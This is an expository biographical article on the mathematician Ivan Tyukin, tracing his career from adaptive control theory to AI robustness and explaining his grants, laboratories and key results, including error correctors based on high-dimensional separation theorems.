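# Ivan Tyukin: a mathematician's career from adaptive control to the robustness of AI

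## Education, posts, funded projects and present role

Ivan Tyukin is a mathematician who studies the reliability of artificial intelligence systems: when their errors can be repaired, how small a disturbance can upset them, and whether their behaviour can be verified in advance. He came to this work from adaptive control, the theory of steering systems whose equations are partly unknown, using controllers that adjust themselves as they run. He is now a full professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university in Moscow. Skoltech's *Ivan Tyukin* also lists him as head of its Laboratory for Reliable, Adaptive, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. Many English-language sources still list him at King's College London, where he became a professor in 2022 and spent four of the five years of his main British grant.

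### Education and posts

According to King's College London's *Ivan Tyukin*, Tyukin completed a PhD in 2001 and then worked as a research scientist at the Brain Science Institute of RIKEN, Japan's national institute for the natural sciences. In 2006 he gained a DSc (habilitation), a higher doctorate that Russia and several other countries award to established researchers. He joined the University of Leicester in 2007 as an RCUK Academic Fellow, under a scheme in which the British research councils helped universities turn research posts into permanent academic ones. He became Lecturer in Applied Mathematics there in 2012, Reader in 2014 and Professor in 2018. From 2019 to 2021 he was also an adjunct professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), and in February 2022 he moved to King's as Professor of Mathematical Data Science and Modelling.

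It is harder to establish where he took the two doctorates, and under whom. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian database of mathematicians, is titled *Tyukin, Ivan Yu* and lists him as a "Candidate of technical sciences". This is the Russian counterpart of a PhD in an engineering field, so the 2001 degree was very probably a Russian one. His early papers narrow the place down a little. Terekhov and Tyukin (1999) gave Saint-Petersburg State Electrotechnical University as their affiliation in *A multilayer neural network. II*, which the journal received in February 1998, about three years before the PhD. Tyukin (2003) gave the same university in *Adaptation Algorithms in Finite form for Nonlinear Dynamic Objects*, whose manuscript dates from August 2002. The title page of his 2011 book on adaptation also links him to the university.

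V. A. Terekhov co-wrote three of Tyukin's four earliest papers in that database, so he is the obvious guess for a supervisor, but neither King's nor Math-Net.Ru names a supervisor or an awarding university for either degree. Tyukin most likely gained his PhD in Saint Petersburg, although an address on a paper shows only where someone worked, not who examined the thesis. The evidence is even weaker for the DSc, which he gained after going to Japan.

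The date of his move to Skoltech is also unclear. Skoltech's *Ivan Tyukin Discusses Future AI Talent Needs at AISummit 2024* (2024) describes him as a professor at its Applied AI Center in September of that year. (There he asked, "What happens if backdoors appear in AI, particularly in commercial AI?", a question close to his research on attacks that alter a model from inside.) Yet EasyChair's *SOFSEM 2025*, the programme of a computer science conference held in January 2025, lists him at King's, as does the 7 February 2025 version of the British government's list of its AI fellows, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. Such lists tend to be out of date, but he was a keynote speaker at the conference, and speakers usually supply their own affiliations. The two posts probably overlapped for at least some months. DAMDID's *Invited Talks*, speaker biographies for a 2026 Russian conference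 on data-intensive research, lists King's among the earlier stages of his career but does not state outright that he left or give a year.

The University of Leicester's page *Professor Ivan Tyukin* still lists him as Professor of Applied Mathematics there, though he left nearly five years ago, and its newest publications date from 2021. It remains useful as a record of his interests when he was turning from control towards AI.

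According to Math-Net.Ru, Tyukin became an associate editor of the Elsevier journal *Communications in Nonlinear Science and Numerical Simulation* in 2015 and an editor in 2019. DAMDID still lists him as an editor in 2026. His Leicester profile also lists him as a member of the technical committee on adaptive and learning systems of IFAC, the International Federation of Automatic Control.

### Classifiers, dimension and two kinds of stability

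Much of Tyukin's later work concerns classifiers, which are systems that assign each input to one of several classes. For example, a classifier might sort heart scans by whether they show a scar. A neural network usually first turns the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the image, and then computes the class from that list. The length of the list is the vector's dimension.

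The first research interest that King's College London lists for Tyukin is the meeting point of high-dimensional geometry and concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends on many independent variables, but not too strongly on any of them, to stay very close to its average. If each image were described by two numbers, it could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the simplest classifier would be a straight line across the sheet. Modern systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per image, and geometry in that many dimensions behaves in ways that two-dimensional pictures do little to prepare us for.

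"Stability" needs more care, because he uses the word for two different things.

In control theory, stability usually means Lyapunov stability, the property that a system started close enough to a target state stays close to it. Formally, the target x* is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that any start with |x(0) − x*| < δ gives |x(t) − x*| < ε at all later times, where x(t) is the state of the system at time t. A pendulum hanging straight down is stable in this sense, but one balanced upright is not, since the slightest nudge sends it far away.

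In his AI work, a classifier is stable at an input x if small changes to x don't change the class f(x) that it assigns, so that f(x + d) = f(x) for every disturbance d below some chosen size. Stability can also be defined for changes to the model, where the input is fixed and the answer stays the same when a few of the network's internal numbers are altered. Neither definition involves approaching a target, and neither needs to involve time. A stable answer can still be wrong, and a classifier can be right about every picture in a test set even if a tiny change to any of them would change its answer.

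Both uses appear on the same Leicester page. Tyukin writes there of "unstable target dynamics", meaning the pendulum's kind of instability. In the page's promise of "certifiably stable" AI systems, the stability is the classifier's kind. The 1999 papers with Terekhov concern a neural network, but they belong with control because their subject is the stability of its *learning process*, which unfolds in time.

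### The ARaISE fellowship

One grant funded much of Tyukin's turn to AI. On 27 November 2020 UKRI, the United Kingdom's main public research funder, announced fifteen Turing AI Acceleration Fellowships, backed by £20 million of government money. The five-year awards were meant to bring mid-career researchers "towards a world-leading position" by the time they ended. Tyukin, then still at Leicester, won one for a project called "Adaptive, Robust, and Resilient AI Systems for the FuturE", or ARaISE. A separate fund for the mathematical sciences added £2.3 million because several of the applications relied heavily on fundamental mathematics. UKRI did not name those applications, though ARaISE would have been a natural candidate.

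UKRI's public record of the grant, *Turing AI Fellowship*, has two entries. The first runs from 1 January 2021 to 31 January 2022 and is for £1,463,403. The second runs from 1 February 2022 to 31 December 2025 and is for £1,301,722. It is marked as a transfer of the first, because the grant moved with Tyukin from Leicester to King's. Adding the two figures would therefore count most of the money twice. The fellowship was worth about £1.46 million over five years, and the smaller sum is presumably what remained when he moved.

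In his abstract, Tyukin cites a forecast that AI could add £232 billion to the British economy by 2030, and argues that the gain depends on whether people can understand and trust the systems. He attributes the present lack of trust to "uncertified data-driven AI", limited by biased data and poor transparency. The 2020 announcement described the consequences more bluntly: wrong medical diagnoses, incorrect financial advice, and "crashes of autonomous cars at scale". Tyukin also argues that a system that cannot learn while in use accumulates technical debt, the later cost of maintaining software built in a hurry.

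This is a case for funding, and neither text defines "uncertified" or gives a count of the harms it warns of. By 2020, regulators were already clearing some AI products, including medical ones, on the strength of test results. The "provable and practically relevant performance guarantees" sought in the abstract go further. Such a guarantee would be a theorem about how the system will behave, whereas a regulator would normally have a score on a sample of past cases. The lack of such guarantees is a real gap that a mathematician might hope to address, whether or not it was about to cause car crashes on a large scale.

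ARaISE therefore aimed to develop a theory for building AI that adapts and withstands disturbance, with guarantees, and methods for maintaining systems already in use. It also aimed to find the fundamental limits of data-driven AI, regardless of the application or learning algorithm. This last aim is somewhat in tension with the others, because proving that a guarantee is impossible advances the theory but disappoints anyone who wanted the guarantee. The fellowship's reports to UKRI include both kinds of result, such as tools for correcting errors and a new class of attack.

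Eleven organisations were project partners. The health partners were AstraZeneca, University Hospitals of Leicester NHS Trust, the Leicester biomedical research centre of the National Institute for Health and Care Research, and the Trauma Audit Research Network, which collects hospital data on badly injured patients. The industrial partners included Toyota, the IT companies CGI and NTT DATA, and smaller firms such as Tangi0, Synoptix and Visual Management Systems. The record lists Airbus as a collaborator.

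The record describes actual work with only a few of the listed partners. In a European Space Agency project with Airbus, Tyukin's group was to help build an AI module that would fit mathematical models of a spacecraft's thermal shield to measured data. With the trauma network, the group analysed patient data, built models to predict how patients would fare after major injury, and looked into adding error correctors, small devices that detect a known mistake of an AI system and correct the output without retraining the system. UKRI's records list no finished results from either collaboration except the award of the space grant. The heart work went further, and in 2023 Tyukin and colleagues published MyI-Net, a fully automatic system that finds and measures heart attack damage in magnetic resonance images. They were developing it with the Leicester centre, aiming to try it in clinics.

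### Other grants and policy work

The fellowship's record also lists further awards, but UKRI does not state Tyukin's role in the three below. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave £619,667 to SLAIDER, which ran from September 2023 to April 2025. The project was about "digital twins", computer models that are kept in step with a real object or patient by incoming data, and aimed to speed up the care of people who arrive at hospital as respiratory emergencies. The European Commission gave €4,887,940 to AUTOMATA, a project to automate the digitisation of archaeological stone tools and ceramics, which began in August 2024 and runs into early 2029. The record lists AUTOMATA twice, with the same project number and end dates a month apart, so this is one award. A sum that large is almost certainly for the whole consortium, and the share for Tyukin's group is not given. The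 Royal Academy of Engineering funded a £98,000 industry fellowship from August 2023 to September 2025, but the record does not name its holder.

University of Leicester's *Research projects* lists Tyukin as a co-investigator on an earlier archaeology project, Arch-I-Scan, for which the Arts and Humanities Research Council provided £999,906 between 2020 and 2023. The archaeologist Penelope Allison led it, and the other co-investigators were two Leicester mathematicians, Evgeny Mirkes and Tyukin's closest collaborator, Alexander Gorban. The software was meant to recognise a piece of Roman tableware and record its details when a specialist or an amateur pointed a phone at it. As with hospital scans, good labelled examples of pottery are scarce, and in 2021 Tyukin, Allison, Mirkes and two colleagues published a paper on using synthetic data to make up for the shortage.

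His documented policy work is modest and confined to Britain. The University of Leicester lists him as a member of the data governance task force of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which examines AI's economic, social and ethical implications. Such groups are informal, draw members from both Houses and cannot make law. He also contributed to "Data: a new direction", the 2021 consultation in which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed changes to the country's data protection rules. UKRI lists this under policy influence, a standard category in grant reporting, but does not describe what the submission argued or whether the department acted on it. The submission goes a small way towards the aim of ARaISE, which was to help practitioners "influence policy and prevent incidents before they occur".

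### The Moscow laboratory and the joint laboratory in Qingdao

In March 2025, Skoltech (2025) announced that the Russian Science Foundation had awarded Tyukin 108 million roubles, roughly £1 million at the time, to set up the Skoltech laboratory. ARaISE still had nine months left at King's. The AI institute AIRI joined the laboratory as industrial partner, and the participating professors include Nikolay Brilliantov, who published with Tyukin on the physics of self-propelled particles in 2020.

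The new programme effectively continues the British one. It will study resistance to disturbances "both in the data and in the structure of models", which are the two forms of stability in AI. It will also look for ways to adapt a system to new conditions and data without costly modification, as error correctors are meant to do. Its newer focus is on generative and language models and the factual accuracy of their output. Tyukin named medicine, healthcare, law and security as the areas of use.

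In May 2026 he also became co-head of the International Joint Laboratory of AI for Industry, which Skoltech and Qingdao University of Science and Technology founded during an official visit by Vladimir Putin to China. The other co-head is Dianhui Wang of the Qingdao university. Skoltech (2026) describes the laboratory's main purpose as getting technology into factories in both countries, and its programme is much more applied than anything in ARaISE. One strand develops Wang's theory of random configuration networks, and another builds computing systems that make decisions on their own in complex industrial settings. A third applies AI to the chemistry and manufacture of synthetic rubber, from controlling reactions to early warning of faults, and the last uses digital twins to manage equipment over its working life. Tyukin described the reliability and robustness of the AI as a priority in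 all four.

China Daily's *Sino-Russian joint lab for industrial AI launched in Qingdao* (2026) dates the lab's inauguration to 18 May and cites Tyukin as saying that researchers on the two sides began working together around 2009, when he had been at Leicester for two years. The article also calls him director of Skoltech's AI Center. This appears to be a mistake, because Skoltech lists him as head of one laboratory within the center, and DAMDID names another mathematician, Ivan Oseledets, as the center's director.

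## Adaptive control when the target is not stable

### A trolley with unknown drag

A motorised trolley illustrates adaptive control. Its speed v changes at the rate v′ = −θv + u, where u is the push from the motor and θ is the unknown strength of the drag. The controller has to bring the trolley to a chosen speed v* and keep it there.

If the designer knew θ, a push of u = θv − k(v − v*), for some positive number k, would cancel the drag. The speed error e = v − v* would then obey e′ = −ke and decay exponentially. Without θ, the controller uses an estimate θ̂, which leaves part of the drag uncancelled, so the error obeys e′ = (θ̂ − θ)v − ke. The textbook rule for improving the estimate while the trolley runs is θ̂′ = −γve, where the positive number γ sets how fast the estimate changes. If the trolley is too slow, e is negative, so the estimated drag goes up and the motor pushes harder.

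We can see why this works from the quantity V = e²/2 + (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ). When we differentiate V and substitute the two equations above, the terms containing the unknown θ cancel, leaving V′ = −ke². So V never rises, and it falls whenever there is a speed error. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, and control theorists call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.

The trolley is an easy case in three ways. Its unknown parameter enters the equation as a multiplier. Its target motion is Lyapunov stable, since with the right θ the error shrinks from any starting value. A Lyapunov function for that motion, e²/2, is obvious. The standard theory required all three conditions. In 2005, Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen set out to relax them together in *Adaptation and Parameter Estimation in Systems with Unstable Target Dynamics*.

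Danil Prokhorov worked at Ford's research laboratory, and Cees van Leeuwen was Tyukin's colleague in RIKEN's laboratory for perceptual dynamics. Several of the paper's examples of useful instability come from perception. Sensory systems are thought to detect faint signals by letting an oscillation amplify them, and some models of vision group the parts of an image through synchrony that comes and goes. A controller that forced these systems into a steady state would stop both processes from working.

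### Gentler control

Even a trolley can violate the first requirement. Friction is stronger between surfaces that are barely moving than between surfaces that are sliding, and a common model of this "stiction" is θ₀exp(−θ₁v²), where v is velocity. The parametrization is nonlinear because θ₁ is inside the exponential. The usual remedy was dominance, which meant working out how large the friction term could get and then applying enough control to outweigh it whatever the parameters were.

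Tyukin and colleagues object that dominance always overcompensates. The terms it overpowers are likely to be the ones that express the physics of the system, and the target motion may depend on them. The three researchers wanted a controller that would modify a system's own motion without destroying it. Their objection is strong when we want to keep the natural motion, as in a model of a nerve cell. It is much weaker for a lift, where the friction curve doesn't matter as long as the lift stops at the right floor. Dominance also covers a wider range of nonlinear terms, and Tyukin and colleagues deliberately gave up some of that generality.

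Their method starts from an error function ψ, which is zero wherever the system is doing what it should. For the trolley ψ is just v − v*, but ψ = 0 can also describe a whole surface of acceptable states. They choose the feedback so that

ψ′ = f(θ) − f(θ̂) − φ(ψ),

where f(θ) is the unknown term, f(θ̂) is the controller's imitation of it, and φ sets the motion that would remain if the imitation were perfect.

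They replace the Lyapunov function for that motion with a bound on how its inputs affect its outputs. If the mismatch f(θ) − f(θ̂) has finite energy, meaning that its square adds up to a finite total over all time, then ψ and the state of the system must stay bounded. The motion may have an unstable resting point or none at all. It may even be chaotic, as in the Lorenz equations, one of the paper's examples.

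The controller still has to make the energy of the mismatch finite. For this, the unknown term must be monotonic, always rising or always falling with some linear combination of the parameters, α·θ, and it must change no faster than in proportion to α·θ. The weights α may depend on the state. Stiction qualifies because θ₀exp(−θ₁v²) equals exp(ln θ₀ − θ₁v²), which always rises with ln θ₀ − θ₁v². Common models of tyre friction, shock absorbers and the growth of microorganisms also qualify.

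With a monotonic term, the sign of the mismatch shows which way the estimate is wrong. The new rule therefore replaces the error ψ with ψ′ + φ(ψ), which by the equation above is the mismatch itself. For the trolley, e′ + ke takes the place of e, and the rule becomes

θ̂′ = −γv(e′ + ke) = −γv²(θ̂ − θ).

The estimate heads straight for the true value whenever the trolley is moving, whatever the speed error is doing.

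The controller measures only speed, whereas e′ is an acceleration. But speed times acceleration is the rate of change of v²/2, so the controller can compute θ̂ = −γ(v²/2 + k∫ve dt), plus a constant, from the speed alone. Tyukin and colleagues do the same in the general case. They call the rule with the unmeasured derivative a "virtual algorithm" and convert it into a "finite form" that contains only measured quantities, an idea Tyukin had worked on in his 2003 paper. The conversion depends on solving a differential equation, which is always possible when the uncertainty directly affects only one state variable. Otherwise, it may require an auxiliary system.

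The proof is short. Let P be half the squared distance between θ̂ and θ, weighted by the gains. When there are no outside disturbances, the rule gives

P′ ≤ −(f(θ̂) − f(θ))²/D,

where D is the constant that limits how fast f grows. Since P cannot fall below zero, the total energy of the mismatch cannot exceed D times the starting value of P. So the proof still uses an energy-like quantity, but this one measures the error in the parameters, and nobody needs to find one for the target motion.

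None of this makes the estimates correct. If the trolley has a constant friction θ₂ as well as the drag θ₁v, and runs at one steady speed v*, the controller can learn only the total resistance θ₁v* + θ₂. Infinitely many pairs of values give the same total, and the controller can't distinguish them unless the speed changes. Persistent excitation is the precise form of this requirement. It holds if there are a window length L and a number δ > 0 such that, over every time interval of length L, the integral of ααᵀ is at least δ times the identity matrix. This means that the signals probe every direction in parameter space by at least a fixed amount within each window. If f also responds to α·θ at no less than some minimum rate over the relevant range, the estimates converge exponentially fast to the true values.

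With a single gain γ, the guaranteed rate of convergence is proportional to γ/(1 + c²γ²), where c depends on the signals and the window length. Raising the gain above 1/c therefore lowers the guaranteed rate.

### What the conditions leave out

The function sin(θx) shows the limits of monotonicity. Suppose we know only that θ lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The conditions then hold when x is within about 1.1 of zero, and again between roughly 2.6 and 3.4 on either side of zero. These bands get narrower as the initial uncertainty about θ grows. Outside them, the sine may rise or fall with θ, depending on the unknown value of θ, so the right direction for the controller's correction is also unknown. Tyukin and colleagues suggest adding a second control that pushes the system back into one of the bands, with signals that vary enough for the estimate to improve before the system leaves again.

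Multilayer neural networks usually don't meet the conditions either if the weights in all their layers are unknown. Increasing a weight in one layer can raise or lower the output, depending on the sign of a weight in the next layer.

"Unstable" also has a restricted meaning here. The method covers target motion that wanders or oscillates, but not motion in which the error grows without limit, because that breaks the bound on outputs. External disturbances must have finite energy, unless the excitation is strong enough for the system to tolerate small persistent ones. The main results assume that the controller can measure the system's full state, which the authors concede is "hardly ever available" in practice.

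The paper's one worked application is a simulated braking wheel. A tyre grips best at a certain slip, the fraction by which the speed of the wheel's rim falls below that of the vehicle, and the best slip depends on the road. The road surface changed every 8 metres for the first 40. A controller that estimated the surface as it went slowed the wheel to 5 metres per second, where the simulation ended, in 54.95 metres. Holding the slip fixed at 0.2 took 55.32 metres, and holding it at 0.1 took 57.52. The gain over the better fixed setting was 37 centimetres, or less than 1%. The target motion in this example was ψ′ = −ψ, which is as stable as the trolley's. The authors acknowledge that the example illustrates only the nonlinear parametrization, so the more novel half of the theory was not tested in simulation.

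### A search that slows as it succeeds

The following year, Tyukin turned directly to unstable targets, working with van Leeuwen and with Erik Steur and Henk Nijmeijer of Eindhoven University of Technology. *Non-uniform Small-gain Theorems for Systems with Unstable Invariant Sets* (Tyukin, Steur and colleagues, 2006) begins by weakening the definition of an attracting set. Ordinarily, every trajectory that starts in some neighbourhood of the set must stay in that neighbourhood and converge to the set. A weakly attracting set, or Milnor attracting set (after the mathematician John Milnor), requires convergence only from a collection of starting points with positive volume, which need not surround the set.

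One of their examples shows the difference with two equations:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = γx₁².

Set γ = 1. The first equation drives x₁ toward x₂, and near zero x₂ changes so slowly that x₁ stays close to it. Replacing x₁ by x₂ in the second equation gives x₂′ ≈ x₂², whose solution is x₂(t) = x₂(0)/(1 − x₂(0)t).

If both variables start at −0.1, x₂ reaches −0.1/(1 + 9) = −0.01 after 90 time units. It needs about 900 more to reach −0.001, so it keeps approaching zero, but ever more slowly. If they start at +0.1, x₂ moves away from zero instead, and by the approximate formula it doubles in 5 units. A smaller positive start only delays the escape. From +0.001, the system takes about 990 units to reach +0.1. Starting arbitrarily close to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the system stays close, so zero is not Lyapunov stable. It is still weakly attracting, because the system converges to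 it from a whole region of starting points on the negative side.

The general theory covers pairs of systems like this one. One part is contracting, meaning that on its own it settles regardless of where it started. The other part wanders at a speed that depends on how far the first is from its target, so it slows down as the first settles. The theorem gives conditions under which this slowing is enough to keep the whole system bounded for at least some starting points.

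Older "small-gain" theorems apply to a similar problem, in which two stable parts are connected in a loop. Each part has a gain, the factor by which it can amplify its input, and the loop is stable if the product of the gains is less than one. A wandering part may have no finite gain, because a constant input can make it drift forever. The paper illustrates this with x₁′ = −λx₁ + c₁x₂ and x₂′ = −c₂|x₁|, and proves that a region of safe starting points exists if c₁c₂/λ² is below 1/16.

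While x₁ is positive, the two equations are linear, and solving them directly shows that some starting points lead to zero as long as c₁c₂/λ² is at most 1/4. Above 1/4, x₂ falls past zero, and because it can only decrease, the system diverges. The theorem's condition is therefore four times stricter than necessary in this case. That seems acceptable, since the theorem requires only bounds on inputs and outputs and can be used when the exact equations are unknown.

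In practice, this method can be used to find unknown parameters. The controller sweeps its guess through the whole range of possible values at a speed proportional to the error. The sweep continues while a bad guess keeps the error large, then slows to a halt as the error shrinks near a good one. If a disturbance pushes the guess past the right value, the sweep eventually returns to it, so the one-sided attraction does less harm than in the two-equation example.

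Tyukin and colleagues tried this on x′ = −x + sin(xθ + θ) + u, with θ between −1 and 1. The 2005 method could handle terms like this sine only in bands. Their theorem requires a sweep gain below about 0.06, and they ran the simulation at 0.05 with a true θ of 0.3.

The second, harder test used the Hindmarsh–Rose model, which describes the electrical activity of a nerve cell with two variables, the voltage across the membrane and the ionic currents. Experimenters can rarely measure the currents. Two parameters of the current equation were unknown, one between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 2 and 3. Two oscillators, with frequencies in the ratio π to 1, varied the guesses for these parameters. Because π is irrational, the pair of guesses never repeats exactly and eventually passes close to every combination of values in the two ranges. In the simulation, the guesses ended up near the true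 values of 0.5 and 2.5.

The theorem guarantees only that the guess will settle at some value that brings the error within a set tolerance. Showing that this value is the true one requires a further excitation condition. The search also scales badly. To come within 1% of the range of each parameter, it has to visit about 10,000 cells for two parameters and 10²⁰ for ten. The method therefore suits a model of one neuron much better than a system with many unknowns.

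### *Adaptation in Dynamical Systems*

Much of this work went into *Adaptation in Dynamical Systems* (Tyukin, 2011), a 410-page monograph that Cambridge University Press published when Tyukin was at Leicester. Tyukin defines adaptation as a feature of a system that aims at "the best possible performance" when models of the system and its environment are incomplete. The definition does not mention parameters or stability, and it would fit an animal as well as a machine. In the third chapter, *The problem of adaptation in dynamical systems*, he narrows it to a regulatory response to changes in the environment. He borrows the terms from control theory and admits in that chapter that this brings "a certain bias".

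The first of the book's three parts gives the background and explains where conventional adaptive control stops working. The second contains the theory. Its opening chapter, *Input–output analysis of uncertain dynamical systems*, shows that several familiar kinds of stability are all forms of continuity of a map from inputs or starting points to behaviour. Continuity means that we can bring the behaviour as close as we like to the desired one by starting close enough. Tyukin argues that real applications seldom need arbitrary closeness, so boundedness is often enough for a theory of adaptation. The next chapter turns this into algorithms, with the virtual algorithm as the main tool, and extends them to non-monotonic parametrizations.

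The last part applies the theory to recurrent neural networks, template matching in images and estimating the hidden variables of neurons. The intended readers were researchers and graduate students in cybernetics, mathematical modelling and neuroscience.

Engineers in some distant fields have cited the book. Lee, Ghorawat and Singh cited it in a 2016 paper that used finite-form adaptation to control wing rock, a rolling oscillation that aircraft can develop when they fly with the nose high. That paper has the method in its title, which is better evidence of adoption than a citation alone. Picasso, Caporale and Colaneri cited the book in 2014 and 2018 in work on railway braking. The work on neurons was by Tyukin himself and Victor Kazantsev, who published papers in 2012 on how coupled neuronal oscillators tune their own spiking. Tyukin also continued to develop the theory of unstable systems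 with Gorban and Nijmeijer.

### Neural networks from the start

Tyukin worked on neural networks before any of this. In 1996, five years before his PhD, he and V. A. Terekhov co-wrote a conference paper about training multilayer networks for control. The two 1999 papers, *A multilayer neural network. I* and its sequel, followed. That year, he and Terekhov published a 265-page book in Russian on neural control systems with D. V. Efimov and V. N. Antonov.

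In *Dynamic Algorithms of Multilayered Neural Networks Training in Generalized Training Plant*, Efimov, Zakharenkova and colleagues, from the same group, trained a neural network to control a machine. They used gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error. If the steps are too large, the error can grow. To keep training stable, they used the training error minus its minimum value as the Lyapunov function and worked out which step sizes make it fall.

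Let s be the step size, a the squared length of the gradient, λ a bound on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and r the part of the change that a linear approximation misses. The error falls if

λas² − as + 2r < 0.

Any step below 1/λ satisfies the inequality when r is negligible, but no step does when r is too large, and the rule is then to stop training. λ depends on the machine, the network and its current weights, so the safe step changes during training. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a larger step might also have worked.

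The group also trained a small network with three hidden neurons to control a chaotic model of a chemical reaction. They reported that it followed the desired oscillation while interfering minimally with the system's own dynamics. This was one simulation, but the group already preferred gentle control several years before the argument against dominance.

The network in these experiments learned by changing its weights. Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002), in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, reviewed how a recurrent network, one that feeds its past activity back into itself, can adapt to new conditions while its weights stay fixed. They argued that this ability, which they called meta-learning, is a natural consequence of the network's earlier training. The network's changing activity holds what it has learned about the new conditions. Tyukin gave the subject a chapter in the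 2011 book. Large language models do something comparable when they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

Both early partnerships lasted. Terekhov was again a co-author in 2018. According to Math-Net.Ru, Prokhorov also wrote with Tyukin and Terekhov in 2002 on when adaptive control algorithms apply to nonconvex problems. He was still a co-author in 2023, on work about the limits of what can be verified about deep learning.

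## Correcting AI errors in high dimensions, with Alexander Gorban

### From control theory to machine learning

Alexander Gorban has held the chair in applied mathematics at Leicester since 2004, and Tyukin arrived there in 2007. The International Neural Network Society's *Alexander Gorban* lists a PhD in differential equations and mathematical physics (1980), a higher doctorate in biophysics (1990), and work at the Russian Academy of Sciences and ETH Zürich. His research ranges from chemical kinetics to neural networks.

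Tyukin and Gorban were publishing together on control theory by 2013. They had moved into machine learning by 2016, when two engineers joined them, Richard Burton of the chip designer ARM and Ilya Romanenko of the imaging company Spectral Edge. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) addressed the practical problem of fixing a mistake in an AI system already in use.

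Suppose a camera system that detects pedestrians keeps mistaking one type of lamp post for a person. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, describe the problems with labelling the lamp posts correctly and retraining the network. Preserving the network's existing skills requires the full original training set and a great deal of computing for each error. Retraining can also introduce new errors, and nobody knows in advance how likely that is.

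Gorban doesn't expect better training to eliminate AI errors. On megagrant.ru, the site of a Russian research grant programme, he calls them "the price of robustness, universality, intuition". Developers do retrain and replace their models. The case for correcting errors without retraining is strongest when an error needs fixing immediately, or when the system's owner no longer has the training data.

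### How a corrector works

The team proposed leaving the network unchanged and attaching an error corrector to it. For the lamp post, an engineer would first record the feature vector the network computed when it made the mistake. The engineer would then collect the feature vectors of many cases the network got right, subtract their average from all the vectors, and rescale the data so that they spread about equally in all directions.

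For each new input, the corrector takes the input's adjusted vector z and the error's adjusted vector x and computes their inner product (x,z) by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The points z where (x,z) equals a fixed threshold form a flat boundary at right angles to x. If z lies beyond the boundary, the corrector changes "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Otherwise, it leaves the network's answer unchanged.

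This is a version of the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. One formula gives the boundary without iterative training, and a single artificial neuron can apply it. The corrector leaves the original network unchanged, so the engineer can remove it if it does harm.

On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate a dot at the edge of a cluster from the rest, but not a dot in the middle. A corrector can therefore isolate an error only if the error lies at the edge of the cluster, as nearly every point does in high dimensions.

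### Why the boundary usually exists

In the simplest case, the error x is a random point, uniformly distributed in the n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The M correctly handled cases are fixed points y in the same ball. The boundary passes through x, so x is separated from the others if (x,x) > (x,y) for every y.

For a single y, the test fails when (x,x) − (x,y) ≤ 0. Adding |y|²/4 to both sides completes the square:

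|x − y/2|² ≤ |y|²/4.

The test therefore fails only if x lies in a smaller ball, centred at y/2, whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to y. Since |y| is at most 1, the radius of the smaller ball is at most 1/2. Halving the radius of an n-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2ⁿ, so x lands there with probability at most 1/2ⁿ. There are M of these smaller balls, one for each y, and the chance of landing in at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

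P(any separation fails) ≤ M/2ⁿ.

Each extra dimension halves the bound. With a million points, the bound is about 977 for n = 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, but for n = 30 it is about 0.001.

This argument, which underlies *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020), holds even if the points y are not random. An opponent could place them anywhere in the ball, as long as they did so before x is drawn.

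Results of this kind are called stochastic separation theorems, and some cover every point in a set at once. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, calculated that if we pick 2.7 million points uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, there is a probability above 99% that each point can be separated from all the others by its own flat boundary.

### What real data do to the bound

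The boundary has to lie a little away from x, because the next picture of the same lamp post will give a slightly different vector, which could easily fall on the wrong side of a boundary through x itself. The test therefore becomes α(x,x) > (x,y) for some α below 1. The same algebra then gives smaller balls of radius up to 1/(2α), and the bound becomes M/(2α)ⁿ. With α = 0.8 and a million points, the bound for 30 dimensions rises from 0.001 to 0.75. It takes about 50 dimensions to bring it below 0.0001.

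Real feature vectors are not uniformly distributed either. In 2016 Gorban and colleagues simulated 10,000 points from a normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and counted how many passed the simple test with α = 1. About 77% passed in 20 dimensions and 98% in 30. For a uniform ball, the M/2ⁿ bound already guarantees 99% in 20 dimensions. The effect therefore also occurs with normally distributed points, but it needs more dimensions.

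The later theorems allow for uneven data. Suppose the density of x is at most C/rⁿ times the uniform density, where C is a constant and r is below 1. The chance of landing in any one smaller ball then rises by at most that factor, so the bound becomes MC/(2rα)ⁿ, which still shrinks as the dimension grows if 2rα is above 1. In an example from Gorban and colleagues with 100 dimensions, α = 0.8, r = 0.9 and C = 1, the density may reach 37,600 times the uniform one, and a random point is separable from nearly 70 trillion others with 99% probability.

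That allowance is smaller than it sounds. Volume falls so fast with radius in 100 dimensions that a distribution spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.9 already uses the whole allowance. In effect, the condition excludes any small region that holds a large share of the probability. An AI system's errors could well gather in such regions, since a lamp post mistaken for a pedestrian presumably has features much like a pedestrian's.

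*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* extends the theory to log-concave distributions, a broad family that includes the bell curve, and to mixtures of them. It also relaxes the usual assumption that data points are independent. With these results, the objection that the theorem applies only to data in a ball no longer holds. An engineer still can't tell from them which family of distributions a particular network's features belong to.

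Dimension is the more serious problem, because n in these formulas can be much smaller than the number of features. If a thousand features all rise and fall together, the data lie along a line and have one dimension. The 2021 paper gives an example from toxicology. Researchers described each of 62 chemicals by 522,242 measurements of fluorescence, but five numbers computed from these were enough to distinguish skin irritants from harmless substances with over 90% sensitivity and specificity.

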